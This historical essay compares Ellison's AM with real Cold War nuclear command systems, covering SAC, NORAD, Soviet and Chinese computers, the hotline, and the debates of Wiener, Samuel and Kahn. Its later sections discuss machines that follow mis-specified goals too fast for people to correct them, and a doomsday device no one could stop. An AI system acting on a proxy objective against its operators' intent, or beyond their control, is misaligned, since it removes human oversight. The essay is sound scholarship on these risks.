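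Between November 1957 and January 1958, SAC tested whether bomber crews flying to their turning points could pick up the code from ground stations on the way. They flew 65 missions and succeeded in 50. SAC blamed most of the failures on poorly briefed crews and weak ground support, and judged the method basically reliable. In a real war, however, about a quarter of those crews would have turned back with their bombs because they had not received the code. From March 1960 the crews had a better radio system, but it depended on four ground stations that a missile could easily destroy, and nuclear explosions might also black out the signals. The procedure thus reduced the risk of accidental war but made retaliation less certain, and a Soviet planner might have noticed that destroying the transmitters would make the bombers turn back.

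SAC received its first Atlas missiles in 1959. Unlike bombers, they could not wait at a turning point for a further order. Launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack and before any enemy warhead has exploded, would therefore have committed the country to nuclear war on radar evidence alone. Power publicly doubted that the United States would do it without definite proof of an attack. The Air Force assumed that its missiles would have to remain in place during the first Soviet strike, which is one reason it buried later models in concrete silos.

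### Silence from Greenland, 24 November 1961

SAC wanted its warning data directly from the radar stations, but Air Force headquarters refused. The data went first to NORAD in Colorado and then to SAC in Omaha, so SAC depended on the lines out of Colorado for data from the radar in Greenland.

By the usual account, SAC's lines to NORAD and Thule all went dead at once on the night of 24 November 1961, and the displays showed nothing. The circuits were supposed to run by separate routes so that no single breakdown could cut them all. The officers in Omaha therefore had to consider whether several independent lines had failed by coincidence or somebody had destroyed them. Thule was also one of the first places the Soviet Union would have attacked, since destroying it would blind the warning system.

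SAC alerted its bases, and the crews on ground alert ran to their B-52s and started the engines, under orders not to take off. SAC already had a B-52 in the air near Thule, and its crew radioed the base and reported back that there had been no attack. The crews at home then shut down their engines. The cause was an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado that carried all the supposedly separate circuits.

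Fylingdales was still under construction, so retellings that say SAC lost contact with all three radar stations cannot be right. Ray does not mention the incident, probably because the radars themselves had worked.

In this case, people interpreted silence as a possible attack, without any false report from the machines. Their reasoning was sound, given what they believed about the lines. A device built to launch weapons when communications failed would have followed the same reasoning, but it could not have checked with an aircraft over Greenland. Neither of these alarms seems to have reached the President. In November 1979, another got as far as waking the President's national security adviser, as the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts.

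### Nearly two dozen systems

SAC also needed computers to keep track of its own forces. By 1954 its underground control centre was receiving more information than the staff could sort, and in May 1957 it began testing an IBM 704 alongside the manual methods. The centre was still working with information about the force that was an hour and a half old on average, and sometimes six hours old. Its commander called this information "historical data", useless against an enemy with missiles.

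He asked for a system of linked computers at SAC and its subordinate headquarters, which became known as 465L. It was to transmit, process and display information on the state of the force, so that the commander would know where his aircraft were. The first cost estimate was $107 million. The estimate rose to $339.7 million by October 1959 and $387.6 million by mid-1960, even though the Air Force had removed some of the equipment to save money. The Office of the Secretary of Defense asked why anyone should build the system if the first Soviet missiles would destroy it. SAC replied that it would be worth having for peacetime training alone. The Pentagon was not persuaded, and in July 1961 it limited 465L to the period before an attack. The system took more than six years to reach even a limited working state.

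465L was one of the nearly two dozen systems in Volmar's history. His idea that problems and solutions meet more or less by chance comes from the garbage-can model in organisational sociology, in which the people who match them are often the most energetic rather than the most senior. Volmar quotes Norman Kristy, a RAND Corporation analyst who visited SAGE sites in 1963 and reported a common opinion that SAGE "was designed backward", starting with a computer and then finding a use for it.

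465L only partly fits this model. SAC's problem was real and predated the machine, and SAC had asked for electronic help as early as 1954. By 1959, however, its main problem was surviving a missile attack, and the programme was still aimed at the earlier problem.

Other projects tried to protect the computers. NORAD's control centre was in a windowless building above ground, and planners wanted one that could withstand a bomb. The Air Force had meant to have it ready by about 1963, but NORAD did not move in until 1966, a year before Ellison's story appeared. The new centre housed the country's main warning computers in chambers blasted out of the granite of Cheyenne Mountain, near Colorado Springs, where steel buildings stood on springs to absorb the shock. These chambers are the nearest real counterpart to AM's caverns, but orders to SAC's bombers and missiles came from elsewhere.

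In late 1962 the Pentagon placed its command systems under a single scheme, the World-Wide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS, pronounced "wimex"). Pearson's *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (2000) describes it as a combination of sensors, command posts, computers and communications networks. It was supposed to cover the whole world and connect all the services, which makes it sound more like AM than anything else the United States had. But the services had bought their equipment separately, for different purposes, and even used different vocabularies, and little changed in the following years. In June 1967, three months after the story's publication, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty* off the Egyptian coast. Orders telling the ship to move further away had gone astray in the communications system. In the late 1970s the Pentagon brought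 in some 30 academics, including anthropologists and sociologists, to suggest improvements to WWMCCS. One of them complained that nobody was examining why so much money went into a system with no clear idea behind it.

In Ellison's story, AM links himself with the Russian and Chinese machines, but when it was published in 1967 the American armed forces were still struggling to connect their own machines to one another.

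### Who gives the order if the President is dead

In September 1960 the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a body of Pentagon analysts, studied what would happen to the chain of command in a surprise attack. American law and custom required a decision by the President or a lawful successor, and nearly all the successors worked in Washington. The group calculated that about 35 missiles would have a better than 90 per cent chance of destroying the entire high command. Most of its 14 headquarters stood next to targets that the Soviet Union would attack anyway, so destroying the command as well would take only 7 to 11 extra weapons. The group thought the President would have between zero and 15 minutes to decide, and the full 15 only if everything worked perfectly.

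Everyone in the line of presidential succession had a telephone number for the Joint War Room in the Pentagon, to call if they heard or believed that the President was out of action. The system would work only if the Pentagon survived. The senior officer on duty would have to work out whether the caller was the highest-ranking survivor, perhaps while more calls came in. The analysts pointed out that a single middle-ranking officer might in effect choose who would exercise presidential authority.

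The first of several ways around this difficulty was to delegate the authority in advance. Documents declassified since 1975 show that Eisenhower approved the principle in 1957, and that by the end of 1959 a few senior commanders had written instructions allowing them to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach the President. Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement in some form. Wainstein and colleagues (1975), who either did not know about these instructions or could not mention them, stress instead how reluctant presidents were to delegate.

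The Pentagon analysts of 1960 thought such instructions would do little good. In an all-out attack, the commanders would probably die along with the President. In a smaller or more confusing attack, a commander might misread events and carry out an instruction meant for a different situation. Commanders cut off from one another might each respond differently.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, made a more mechanical proposal the same year. Under an "explicit retaliatory doctrine", political and military leaders would agree beforehand on a level of attack and the response to it. Commanders in control of nuclear weapons would have displays showing where nuclear bombs had exploded, so that they would know why their superiors had gone silent and when the attack had reached the agreed level. The data would presumably have come from the Bomb Alarm System, a network of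 optical sensors near likely targets that the Air Force leased from the telegraph company Western Union. The system was prone to errors and breakdowns. An officer would still have made the final judgement, but sensor data and a rule agreed beforehand would have replaced much of the President's part in it. Wainstein and colleagues object that the proposal ignored the American tradition of political control over such decisions, and do not record that anyone adopted it.

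The Air Force put most of its effort into keeping somebody in command alive. In July 1960 SAC began keeping a converted tanker aircraft at Omaha as a flying command post, ready to leave at 15 minutes' notice. In 42 surprise tests it took off in an average of 11.4 minutes. From 3 February 1961 SAC kept one in the air at all times. The general on board could send up the alert bombers under positive control and pass on a "go" code from higher headquarters. He could take command of SAC only while he had no way of contacting its headquarters or the headquarters immediately below it. The President had similar aircraft and a cruiser, the *Northampton*, which was to sail around Chesapeake Bay and the nearby coast.

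The Emergency Rocket Communications System, which came into service during the 1960s, was the last resort for sending the launch order. A crew would record a message on a radio transmitter and launch it on a rocket, which would broadcast the message over a huge area to bombers and missile crews. The system could reach forces whose telephone lines and ground stations had been destroyed, but it only relayed a decision that someone with authority still had to survive long enough to make.

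Volmar argues that command technology let the government treat awkward questions of political organisation as engineering programmes. He writes mainly about air defence up to 1960, but his point fits the succession problem even better. Whether a general may start a nuclear war on a dead President's behalf is a constitutional question. Officials bought aircraft, rockets and radios for a ship, but the study by Wainstein and colleagues describes them returning to that question repeatedly without any apparent resolution.

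### From the radar to the weapon

From 1960 a joint staff at SAC's headquarters wrote the Single Integrated Operational Plan, which combined the nuclear strikes of all the services. It fixed the target, weapon, route and timing of each strike in advance, so that a short coded message was enough to start all of them. Wainstein and colleagues describe this procedure as "quasi-automatic". The 1961 version could not be stopped after a genuine order had gone out, and it set out no further action for after the forces had used up their first weapons. Kennedy's officials called it "spasm war" and demanded choices. By the mid-1960s the Joint Chiefs had given the President a decision handbook with several options. He could attack only the forces that threatened the United States, those forces and other military targets, or all of these plus cities and industry. He could also spare particular countries,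 or the governments in Moscow and Peking.

If Soviet missiles had crossed the radar beams at Thule in 1966, the radar, computers and cables would have carried the warning to the display in Cheyenne Mountain without anyone's approval. The first human decision would have come when an officer at NORAD judged whether the alarm was real. If he thought it was, or even that it might be, the commander of SAC could have launched the alert bombers without the President's approval, because under positive control they would turn back unless ordered to attack.

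Only the President, or someone acting with his authority, could order an attack. His military advisers would have told him, probably by telephone, roughly how many warheads were coming and roughly where and when they would land. Exercises showed that this was about all anyone would know. He could not have told from it whether the Soviet Union was aiming at cities or missile silos, which he needed to know to use the handbook sensibly. If he had chosen an option, officers at the Pentagon's command centre would have sent it out as a coded order. SAC's controllers could have passed the order by telephone to a loudspeaker in the control room of every bomber base, and by radio to aircraft. In 1960, estimates of the time needed to get an order to the weapons ranged from 2 to 16 minutes.

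Bomber crews and missile officers also had to act before an attack could go ahead. Bomber crews checked the "go" code against their own documents before they flew past the turning point. The Minuteman missile, in service since 1962, needed two officers in an underground control room to turn their keys together, and normally a second pair in another control room to do the same. Nobody could recall the missile after launch.

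Some weapons also had permissive action links, coded locks that prevented anyone from arming the weapon without a code from higher command. Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American nuclear weapons in Europe, many of which allied forces were to use. SAC's bombs generally got the locks much later. So in 1967 the main obstacle to a crew launching a strategic weapon without orders was that several people would have had to conspire, much as with the two "berserk people" in Les Earnest's analysis of the Bomarc.

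### How automatic it was in 1967

Missile detection was automatic, and so was most of the work of relaying warnings. The attack itself was nearly automatic, since planners had settled every detail in advance and the crews had only to carry out the plan. Gorrister's vague phrase about AM "feeding all the killing data" would fairly describe the Single Integrated Operational Plan if anyone had ever fed the plan to a machine that could act on it. Nothing in these histories describes an American computer that could launch a strategic weapon. People always stood between the warning and the attack, from the officer at NORAD to the crews who turned the keys.

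Their freedom to refuse or reconsider is harder to judge. A President with ten minutes, a count of warheads and a short list of prepared attacks would strictly have been in the loop, but he would also have been under great pressure to approve something. The officers of 1960 and 1961 had an easier task because they only had to decide whether an alarm was real, and both times they had a way to check.

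The planners' greatest fear was that the United States would respond to a nuclear attack too weakly or not at all, the opposite of the danger posed by AM. In 1960, Pentagon analysts expected that if the high command died before giving the order, the country could manage at most a "delayed, uncoordinated, and ragged response". Wainstein and colleagues conclude that the ability to command the forces after a nuclear attack never seemed to become more certain, however much money the government spent.

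## Soviet and Chinese military computers before 1967

Gorrister lists a Chinese AM, a Russian AM and a Yankee AM, but the three countries were far from equal in computing when the story appeared in March 1967. *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, a history of the Soviet computer industry, gives 62,500 working computers in the United States in January 1970 and 5,500 in the Soviet Union. China certainly had far fewer. The Soviet armed forces did have computers that tracked aircraft, and in 1961 one of their computers guided a missile close enough to a falling warhead to destroy it. But nobody seems to have found a computer that commanded the armed forces of either the Soviet Union or China.

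### Secret machines and a condemned science

In 1950 the science editor of the Soviet *Literary Gazette* mocked American capitalists for dreaming of obedient robots that would replace human soldiers, who could choose not to fight. His main target was cybernetics, the science of control and communication in machines and living things, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had launched with a book two years earlier. The editor had not read the book. The historian Slava Gerovitch, in Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), thinks he had worked from an issue of *Time* magazine, and perhaps mostly from its cover. Other critics joined in, and one charged that cyberneticians wanted to replace soldiers who had a conscience with "indifferent metallic monsters", a description that fits AM except that AM is not indifferent.

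In January 1950 the Soviet government secretly set two teams competing to build large computers for military calculations. The winner, Strela, went into service in 1954. Seven copies did calculations to help design the hydrogen bomb, simulate the effects of nuclear strikes and plan missile defences, but they had no part in directing battles. The engineers wrote "storage" instead of "computer memory", which might have suggested that machines could think.

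Soviet air defence, like American air defence, needed computers that could keep up with events. Between 1952 and 1955, Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow built two special machines, Diana-1 and Diana-2, to read radar data automatically. In Kiev, a laboratory that Lebedev had founded designed a pair of linked computers to track aircraft by radar and direct jet fighters to intercept them. In *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, Malinovsky (2010) says that he led the group working on the radar data and that the results went into the country's standard anti-aircraft system. SAGE did the same job in the United States, but Malinovsky doesn't say how many centres used the Soviet equipment, how they were connected, or what the operators decided for themselves. He could not publish on many of these subjects before the early 1990s, and Lebedev's work on missile defence became public only in 1990, sixteen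 years after his death.

The Soviet Union never seems to have joined these systems into one. Bryan Leese, an American naval officer writing in the Journal of Advanced Military Studies in 2023, describes three unconnected networks for air defence, missile defence and tracking objects in space. He also cites a 1972 American intelligence estimate, according to which the air defences were formidable but the missile-warning network had no prospect of "becoming effective against a major attack". That judgement would fit the interceptors around Moscow better than a warning network, so Leese may have confused the two. In 1967 the Soviet Union had no equivalent of the American missile-warning radars in regular service, and its own went on duty in the early 1970s.

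### A warhead over Kazakhstan

On 4 March 1961 the Soviet Union launched a medium-range missile from Kapustin Yar, near the lower Volga, towards the Sary-Shagan test range in Kazakhstan, as a target for an experimental missile defence there called System A.

System A depended on a computer called the M-40, which Lebedev designed with his deputy, Vsevolod Burtsev. It ran up to 40,000 operations a second, about half the speed of a SAGE computer, and its main memory held 4,096 numbers. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *M-40 Computer*, it worked in a closed loop, sending its results straight back to the equipment it controlled. Radars found the incoming warhead and sent its position to the computer over radio links. The computer pointed the precise tracking radars, calculated where the warhead was going, and sent steering commands to the interceptor, a two-stage missile called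 the V-1000. As Air Power Australia describes the system, a command from the ground also set off the V-1000's warhead, which could destroy the target with a burst of fragments without a direct hit.

No one had time to take part in the calculation or guidance, because a warhead of that range falls at three or four kilometres a second and covers its last hundred kilometres in about half a minute. Both were therefore more fully automated than in SAGE, where a controller could still talk to a pilot. But the crew at Sary-Shagan knew that a target was coming and roughly when, so the test showed only that a computer could guide an interceptor after people had decided to use it, not that it could tell an attack from a false alarm.

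RIA Novosti's *40 Years Ago Russians Proved That Ballistic Missiles Are Vulnerable* (2001), based on a statement by the missile forces' press service, calls the 1961 test the world's first interception of a ballistic missile and describes a direct hit. Gruntman's *Intercept 1961* calls it the first non-nuclear interception of an intermediate-range missile and notes that the US Army had already intercepted several shorter-range ones. In 1962 Khrushchev boasted that his missiles could hit a fly in outer space. The A-35, the system that grew out of the test, was meant to protect only Moscow and did not enter service until the 1970s (Gruntman, *The Man Who Shot Down a Long-Range Ballistic Missile*, 2018).

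The M-40 is the most likely real ancestor of Ellison's Russian AM, if there was one, because it took in radar data and controlled a weapon without waiting for a person. But it was a purely defensive machine at one test range. The order to launch Soviet missiles at the United States would have travelled separately, by telephone, telegraph and radio, to officers who had to prepare and fire them. Historians have few documents on how that chain worked in the 1960s, and know much less about it than the American studies of 1960 and 1975 reveal about the Strategic Air Command. Perimeter, the Soviet system for sending launch orders if the leadership was dead, came about two decades later.

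### Kitov's letter and Glushkov's plan

Some Soviet engineers did want to connect the country's computers into a single system. Colonel Anatoly Kitov was the deputy head of the Defence Ministry's Computer Centre No. 1, which used Strela for military problems. In January 1959 he wrote to Khrushchev proposing that computers should manage the Soviet economy. That autumn he sent a second report, which his colleagues called the Red Book, proposing to join all the country's computer centres, most of them military, into a national network. Kitov called the centres "double-purpose". Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that they would serve the armed forces and also do economic work in peacetime.

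Kitov opened the report by sharply criticising the Defence Ministry's leaders for adopting computers slowly. This probably ruined the proposal's chances, since he was asking the same people to share their machines with civilians. In 1960 the Communist Party expelled him and the ministry removed him from his post. His centre had designed the M-100, an air defence computer that reached 100,000 operations a second. V. P. Isaev, who worked on it, recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Remembering Anatoliy Ivanovich Kitov* that a ministry commission recommended producing it in quantity. The prototype went to a military college in Kiev, where cadets trained on it.

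SAGE computers in different states were already passing tracks to one another in 1958, so the museum is too generous in also calling Kitov's plan the first in the world for a national computer network. His plan was original in combining military and civilian work. In scope, it is the closest thing in the Soviet record to a machine that keeps growing until it covers the country, though Kitov wanted it to calculate and plan, and the surviving descriptions do not mention launching weapons.

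Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea in the early 1960s. He had also worked out the mathematical theory of aiming for the Kiev air-defence project. His plan for the economy, later known as OGAS (the All-State Automated System of Management), called for a centre in Moscow, a couple of hundred regional centres below it, and thousands of local terminals. A Times Higher Education review of the historian Benjamin Peters's book *How Not to Network a Nation* contrasts this complex, rigid design with the flexible networks American researchers were developing, which could route messages round a broken link.

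Peters blames unregulated competition between Soviet institutions, more than the design, for the failure to build the network. Ministries that controlled factories and supplies did not want a network that would reveal what they were doing. The Defence Ministry was building its own, and in the mid-1960s the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow asked it to open that network to civilian use. An official replied that the ministry was getting all the money it asked for, that the economists were getting none, and that if they cooperated neither side would get any.

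Glushkov once calculated his efficiency as an organiser at four per cent, because he had to talk to 25 officials before the government would consider a problem. The Party authorised research on the system every five years, with very little result.

### The cybernetics gap

By the early 1960s the Soviet press had reversed its position on cybernetics and called it a science of communism, and the Party's 1961 programme included it. The volume *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* described the whole economy as one system that computers could control. Officials in Washington read this and were alarmed. Gerovitch's *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) gives the fullest account of what followed.

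The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set up a branch to study Soviet cybernetics. On 15 October 1962 the branch's head, John J. Ford, was warning Attorney General Robert Kennedy and others about the Soviet work at the home of Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara when news arrived that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba. Ford sent the White House a written summary on 17 October. On 20 October, during the missile crisis, the President's special assistant Arthur Schlesinger wrote that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have whole industries run by "self-teaching computers", and that if the United States continued to neglect cybernetics, "we are finished".

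In November President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to investigate. Wiesner's panel was not impressed. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought Soviet planning by computer was no more than what American companies were already doing. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who was also on the panel, remembered the CIA's thick report as "a fairy story". He pointed out that he and his colleagues could have had all the research money they wanted by endorsing it, which makes their verdict more believable. When Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964, the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

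The CIA continued its warnings in 1964, reporting that architects were designing the centre of the economic network for a site already chosen in Moscow. The institute in charge of that work had a few rooms and no computer. It received its first computer in 1967 and installed it in a local high school, and its first network consisted of two machines. In 1966 CIA analysts counted 350 computer centres that "might become nodes" in the Soviet government's nervous system, but most of them had a single computer and no connection to any other.

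Meanwhile the Americans knew much less about the military computers that did exist, since aerial photographs could show an antenna but not a computer program. The CIA (1961) had drawings of the Sary-Shagan range seven weeks after the intercept, showing a 500-foot antenna and a 900-foot building. In August 1962 CIA's *Preliminary Comments on an Article* (1962) described to the agency's director an article from the top-secret edition of a Soviet military journal. Analysts concluded from the article that the Russians preferred to intercept warheads above 130,000 feet, before the air had slowed any light decoys and separated them from the warheads. But that same year, in *Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, the CIA was still asking American intelligence collectors for basic facts such as radar range, interception height and the order of events in an engagement.

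Public sources were even patchier. The *New York Times* reported on its front page in 1955 that the best Soviet computer equalled the best American ones. In 1962 the editor of *Datamation*, a computing magazine, complained after a tour of the Soviet Union that "the dearth of information is appalling". *What Did the Americans Know?*, a survey of three American periodicals, also describes how the RAND Corporation translated Soviet papers on computing. RAND used only open material, partly to show the CIA how much anyone could learn without spying.

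Most of the fear was economic. People worried that the Soviet Union would produce more and plan better than the West. A few went further. Colonel Raymond Sleeper commanded the US Air Force division that studied foreign technology. In the March–April 1967 issue of the *Air University Review*, an Air Force journal, he warned that Americans might end up under an "authoritarian, centralized, cybernated, world-powerful command and control center in Moscow". Ellison's story came out in the same month. The two men probably did not know of each other, but the idea of one computerised centre ruling the world evidently also circulated outside science fiction magazines.

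### China

China built its first electronic computers with Soviet help. Engineers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing finished the 103, a copy of a small Soviet machine called the M-3, in 1958. The following year they completed the much larger 104, which was based on Lebedev's BESM and carried out about 10,000 operations a second. In 1960, as the two governments fell out, the Soviet Union withdrew its experts, and the Chinese had to continue on their own. The first large machine they designed themselves, the 119, ran in 1964.

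Scientists used these computers to work on nuclear weapons, but did not have enough of them. By Chinese accounts, the physicists who designed the first bomb did many of their early calculations on hand-cranked machines. China tested that bomb, which yielded about 22 kilotons, on 16 October 1964. It launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory in October 1966, and tested a hydrogen bomb of about 3.3 megatons on 17 June 1967, three months after Ellison's story appeared. China went from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb in 32 months, faster than either the United States or the Soviet Union.

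Authority over China's nuclear weapons lay with Mao Zedong and a handful of others, who relied on the telephone. By the usual account of the first test, in 1964, the general in charge phoned Premier Zhou Enlai from the desert to report success, and Mao sent back word to make sure that the explosion had really been nuclear. The government promised that day never to use nuclear weapons first. The army created its missile branch, the Second Artillery, only in July 1966, at the start of the Cultural Revolution, when Mao's campaign against his own officials was disrupting most institutions. China's few missiles used liquid fuel, needed hours of preparation and could not reach the United States. The country had no missile-warning radar, so it could not have launched on warning.

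The record for China is much thinner than for the Soviet Union. Chinese archives are mostly closed, and participants have written largely about the scientific triumph. Western readers at the time had even less information, and the *Datamation* articles on Chinese computers in the survey of American periodicals date from 1975 and 1976. Something important may therefore still be secret. Even so, China had a handful of large computers and little use for one to manage its few slow missiles, so Ellison's Chinese AM is the least plausible of the three.

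### The line between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union did have one link, a direct line that they agreed to set up in June 1963 and that opened on 30 August. During the Cuban crisis, a long letter from Khrushchev had taken about half a day to reach Kennedy because people had to encode, transmit, decode and translate it.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow carried written messages instead of voice calls. The negotiators chose text because a leader speaking through an interpreter could be misheard, and because it gave the other side time to think. The main circuit was a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each side typed in its own language and translated what it received. The Americans sent teletype machines with the Latin alphabet to Moscow, and the Russians sent Cyrillic ones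 to the Pentagon. The machines used five-unit codes of the same family as the talkfields in Ellison's story. A device at each end scrambled the text by combining it with a random key on punched tape. Each country made the tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy.

The leaders first used the line in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its neighbours. Three days later President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft heading towards the Egyptian coast were only going to help the *Liberty*, the ship whose orders had gone astray in the Pentagon's network.

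The hotline let the United States and the Soviet Union exchange written messages, which people wrote, read and answered with no computer connected at either end. China was not connected to it. American and Chinese diplomats met occasionally in Warsaw, and a telephone line ran between Moscow and Beijing, but when Kosygin tried to call Mao during the border fighting of March 1969, the Chinese operator refused to put him through.

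### Could the computers have been joined?

Even if someone had connected the hotline to computers, it would have carried only about 33 bits of text a second, or about 66 words a minute. A single SAGE radar site sent data about 40 times as fast. At the hotline's speed, copying the M-40's main memory to Washington would have taken an hour and a quarter, and sending SAGE's air-defence program to Moscow about 20 hours, even without errors.

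A leased telephone line across Europe, of the kind SAGE used at home, would have solved that in peacetime if two governments had wanted it. The harder problem was that the machines used different data formats and instructions. The M-40 stored numbers in groups of 36 bits, while a SAGE computer used groups of 32 and usually treated each as two separate numbers, so a Soviet aircraft position sent straight into an American computer would have come out as nonsense. Neither machine could have run a program written for the other. To connect them, engineers on both sides would have had to agree what every group of bits meant, including the units of distance and the point on the map from which to measure, and then write a translation program at each end. The connection would also have given each side a way into the other's air defences.

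Jones's *Colossus* avoids this problem by having the two governments supply the connection. AM would have had to make it in the middle of a war, when a cable through London and Copenhagen might not have lasted a day. AM was perhaps clever enough to work out a foreign computer's codes by sending it messages and studying the replies, but he would still have needed a line to send them on and a computer at the other end that accepted messages from unknown senders.

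American researchers had the same trouble. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the Pentagon's computing research programme, funded groups around the country whose machines could not exchange data. In 1963 he sent them a memo, addressed to what he jokingly called the Intergalactic Computer Network, urging them to agree on standards. The resulting network, the ARPANET, made its first connection on 29 October 1969, more than two and a half years after the publication of Ellison's story, in which AM links himself. It joined two research centres in California, with a specially built computer at each end to handle the messages.

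## The argument over automatic retaliation, 1948–1964

No country is known to have had a computer in the 1960s that could order a nuclear attack, but people had been arguing about such machines since 1948, when only a handful of computers existed. The argument began with a question about politics and extended to nuclear war within a few years.

### Dubarle's governing machine

On 28 December 1948, a few weeks after Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, *Le Monde* reviewed it under a headline about a "machine à gouverner", or governing machine. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, calls the headline sensational. The reviewer, Dominique Dubarle, was a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic, according to Futuribles' biographical note *DUBARLE Dominique*. He imagined a machine that would gather information about a whole population, forecast its behaviour and work out the best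 policy. One day it might make up for the failings of politicians, "for better or worse, who knows?", as translated at the start of *The Cybernetic Hypothesis*, a later French political essay. Dubarle feared it would be for the worse, because a state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every contest with its own citizens.

Wiener discussed the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a book for general readers. He thought the governing machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He feared that a small group might use it to control everyone else, or that leaders might govern as narrowly and mechanically as if they already had one. He believed both sides in the Cold War were already governing this way, though neither had a single computer that made policy.

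Wiener taught at MIT, where engineers first sent radar data to the Whirlwind computer in the year the book appeared, so he knew how quickly the armed forces were adopting computers. He had publicly refused to help with weapons research since 1947.

### Too fast to correct

Ten years later Wiener was more worried about the machines themselves. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. His main evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). It gave numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and chose the move with the highest total. It also reviewed earlier games and adjusted the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat its programmer.

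Wiener accepted that people can, in principle, come to understand any machine they build, but he argued that they may understand it too late. A machine can finish its task before anyone has worked out what it is doing, just as a car may hit a wall before the driver can react. An off switch does not solve this, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who falls over because he cannot feel the position of his legs.

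Wiener applied this to nuclear war. He guessed that machines that could not learn were "probably already in use" there, and he expected learning machines to follow. But a learning machine needs experience, and fighting enough real nuclear wars to train one would probably wipe out humanity first. The designers would have to use war games instead, with rules for scoring a victory. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing everything that mattered, including the country. Wiener's everyday example was a bottle factory whose automatic controls maximise production until the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles. He concluded that when a machine acts too quickly for anyone to intervene, people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

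Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. He denied that his program or any other had originality in Wiener's sense. A machine, he argued, was not a genie and had no will. Any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's, or followed from them by rules that the programmer had supplied. He allowed that a program might one day change its own rules or design a better machine, but only because somebody had told it how. He argued that anyone who thought a machine could develop its own will in this way had to believe in magic or think that human will was an illusion too. His view had not softened by 1981, when, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he praised an earlier paper of Wiener's as level-headed but regretted Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation" (Samuel, 1981).

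If Samuel's argument is right, AM could not exist, because nobody programmed its hatred. The argument is much weaker against Wiener, whose examples do not need a machine with a will. The bottle factory follows its owner's instructions, and the Bomarc launch equipment that amplified the noise on a dead telephone line was also doing what it had been set up to do. Samuel was right that such faults trace back to people, but Wiener's complaint was that a nuclear war would leave no time to trace them.

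Wiener returned to the subject in *God & Golem, Inc.*, published in 1964, the year he died. He added a less technical worry, that officials would like having such machines to blame. He predicted that the person who pushed the button in an atomic war would ease his conscience by blaming the machine.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's main research contractor, published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. Wohlstetter (2010) records in *Herman Kahn*, a collection of extracts, that the book grew out of lectures at Princeton and sold 30,000 copies. It is famous partly for a few pages on an imaginary weapon. Air Force Magazine reprinted those pages as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014).

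Kahn asked his readers to suppose that the United States could build, for $10 billion, a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. The builders would protect it, perhaps by putting it thousands of feet underground, and connect it to a computer with hundreds of sensors around the country. If the sensors registered, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, the computer would set the device off. The price was within the range of cost estimates for SAGE. The trigger resembled the retaliation rule the Joint Chiefs proposed the same year, except that it did not involve commanders.

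He then listed six qualities a deterrent should have and judged the machine on each. The reasons in the table come from Kahn's *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* (1960), a *Daedalus* article that repeats the argument.

| A deterrent should be | Kahn's judgement of the doomsday machine |
|---|---|
| Frightening | Nobody could devise anything more frightening. |
| Inexorable | Very good. The signal to fire would travel faster than the blast from an enemy bomb, and no person could lose his nerve or give in to threats. |
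| Persuasive | Very good. Even a simple-minded enemy would understand it. |
| Cheap | Probably good, compared with what the country already spent on weapons. |
| Not accident-prone | Better than missiles or bombers on airborne alert, because it was simpler and had fewer buttons. The risk was still too high to accept. |
| Controllable | Unacceptable. If deterrence failed, the machine would kill too many people, and no one could intervene. |

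The machine did as well as or better than any real weapon on the first five, but Kahn rejected it because of the sixth. He thought that removing the computer and letting leaders decide would not help, because no country would spend billions to give a few people that power over the whole world. He believed most decision-makers would rather surrender or live with a large risk of surprise attack.

Kahn meant the machine as a criticism of how people talked about real weapons. A briefing officer who considered only the first five qualities could make a doomsday machine sound like the best weapon available. Kahn wrote that either some of the weapons then under discussion were also unacceptable or people were describing them in the wrong way, and very likely both. He also asked how many lives it was acceptable to stake on deterrence if three billion were too many. He thought the United States and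 its allies would reluctantly accept the possibility of one or two hundred million deaths, but would refuse a more reliable deterrent if its failure could kill ten times as many.

He also considered a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry" version with a broader task. The United States would publish a list of forbidden Soviet acts, and a computer with good information about world affairs would blow up the world if it detected a violation. The Soviet Union would rush to publish its own list, and the first rule on each would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine. Even if only one list existed, its drafters could not foresee every case, and the first difference of interpretation would end the world. Like Wiener's machine, this one would follow its instructions literally, but they would be a legal code instead of a scoring rule.

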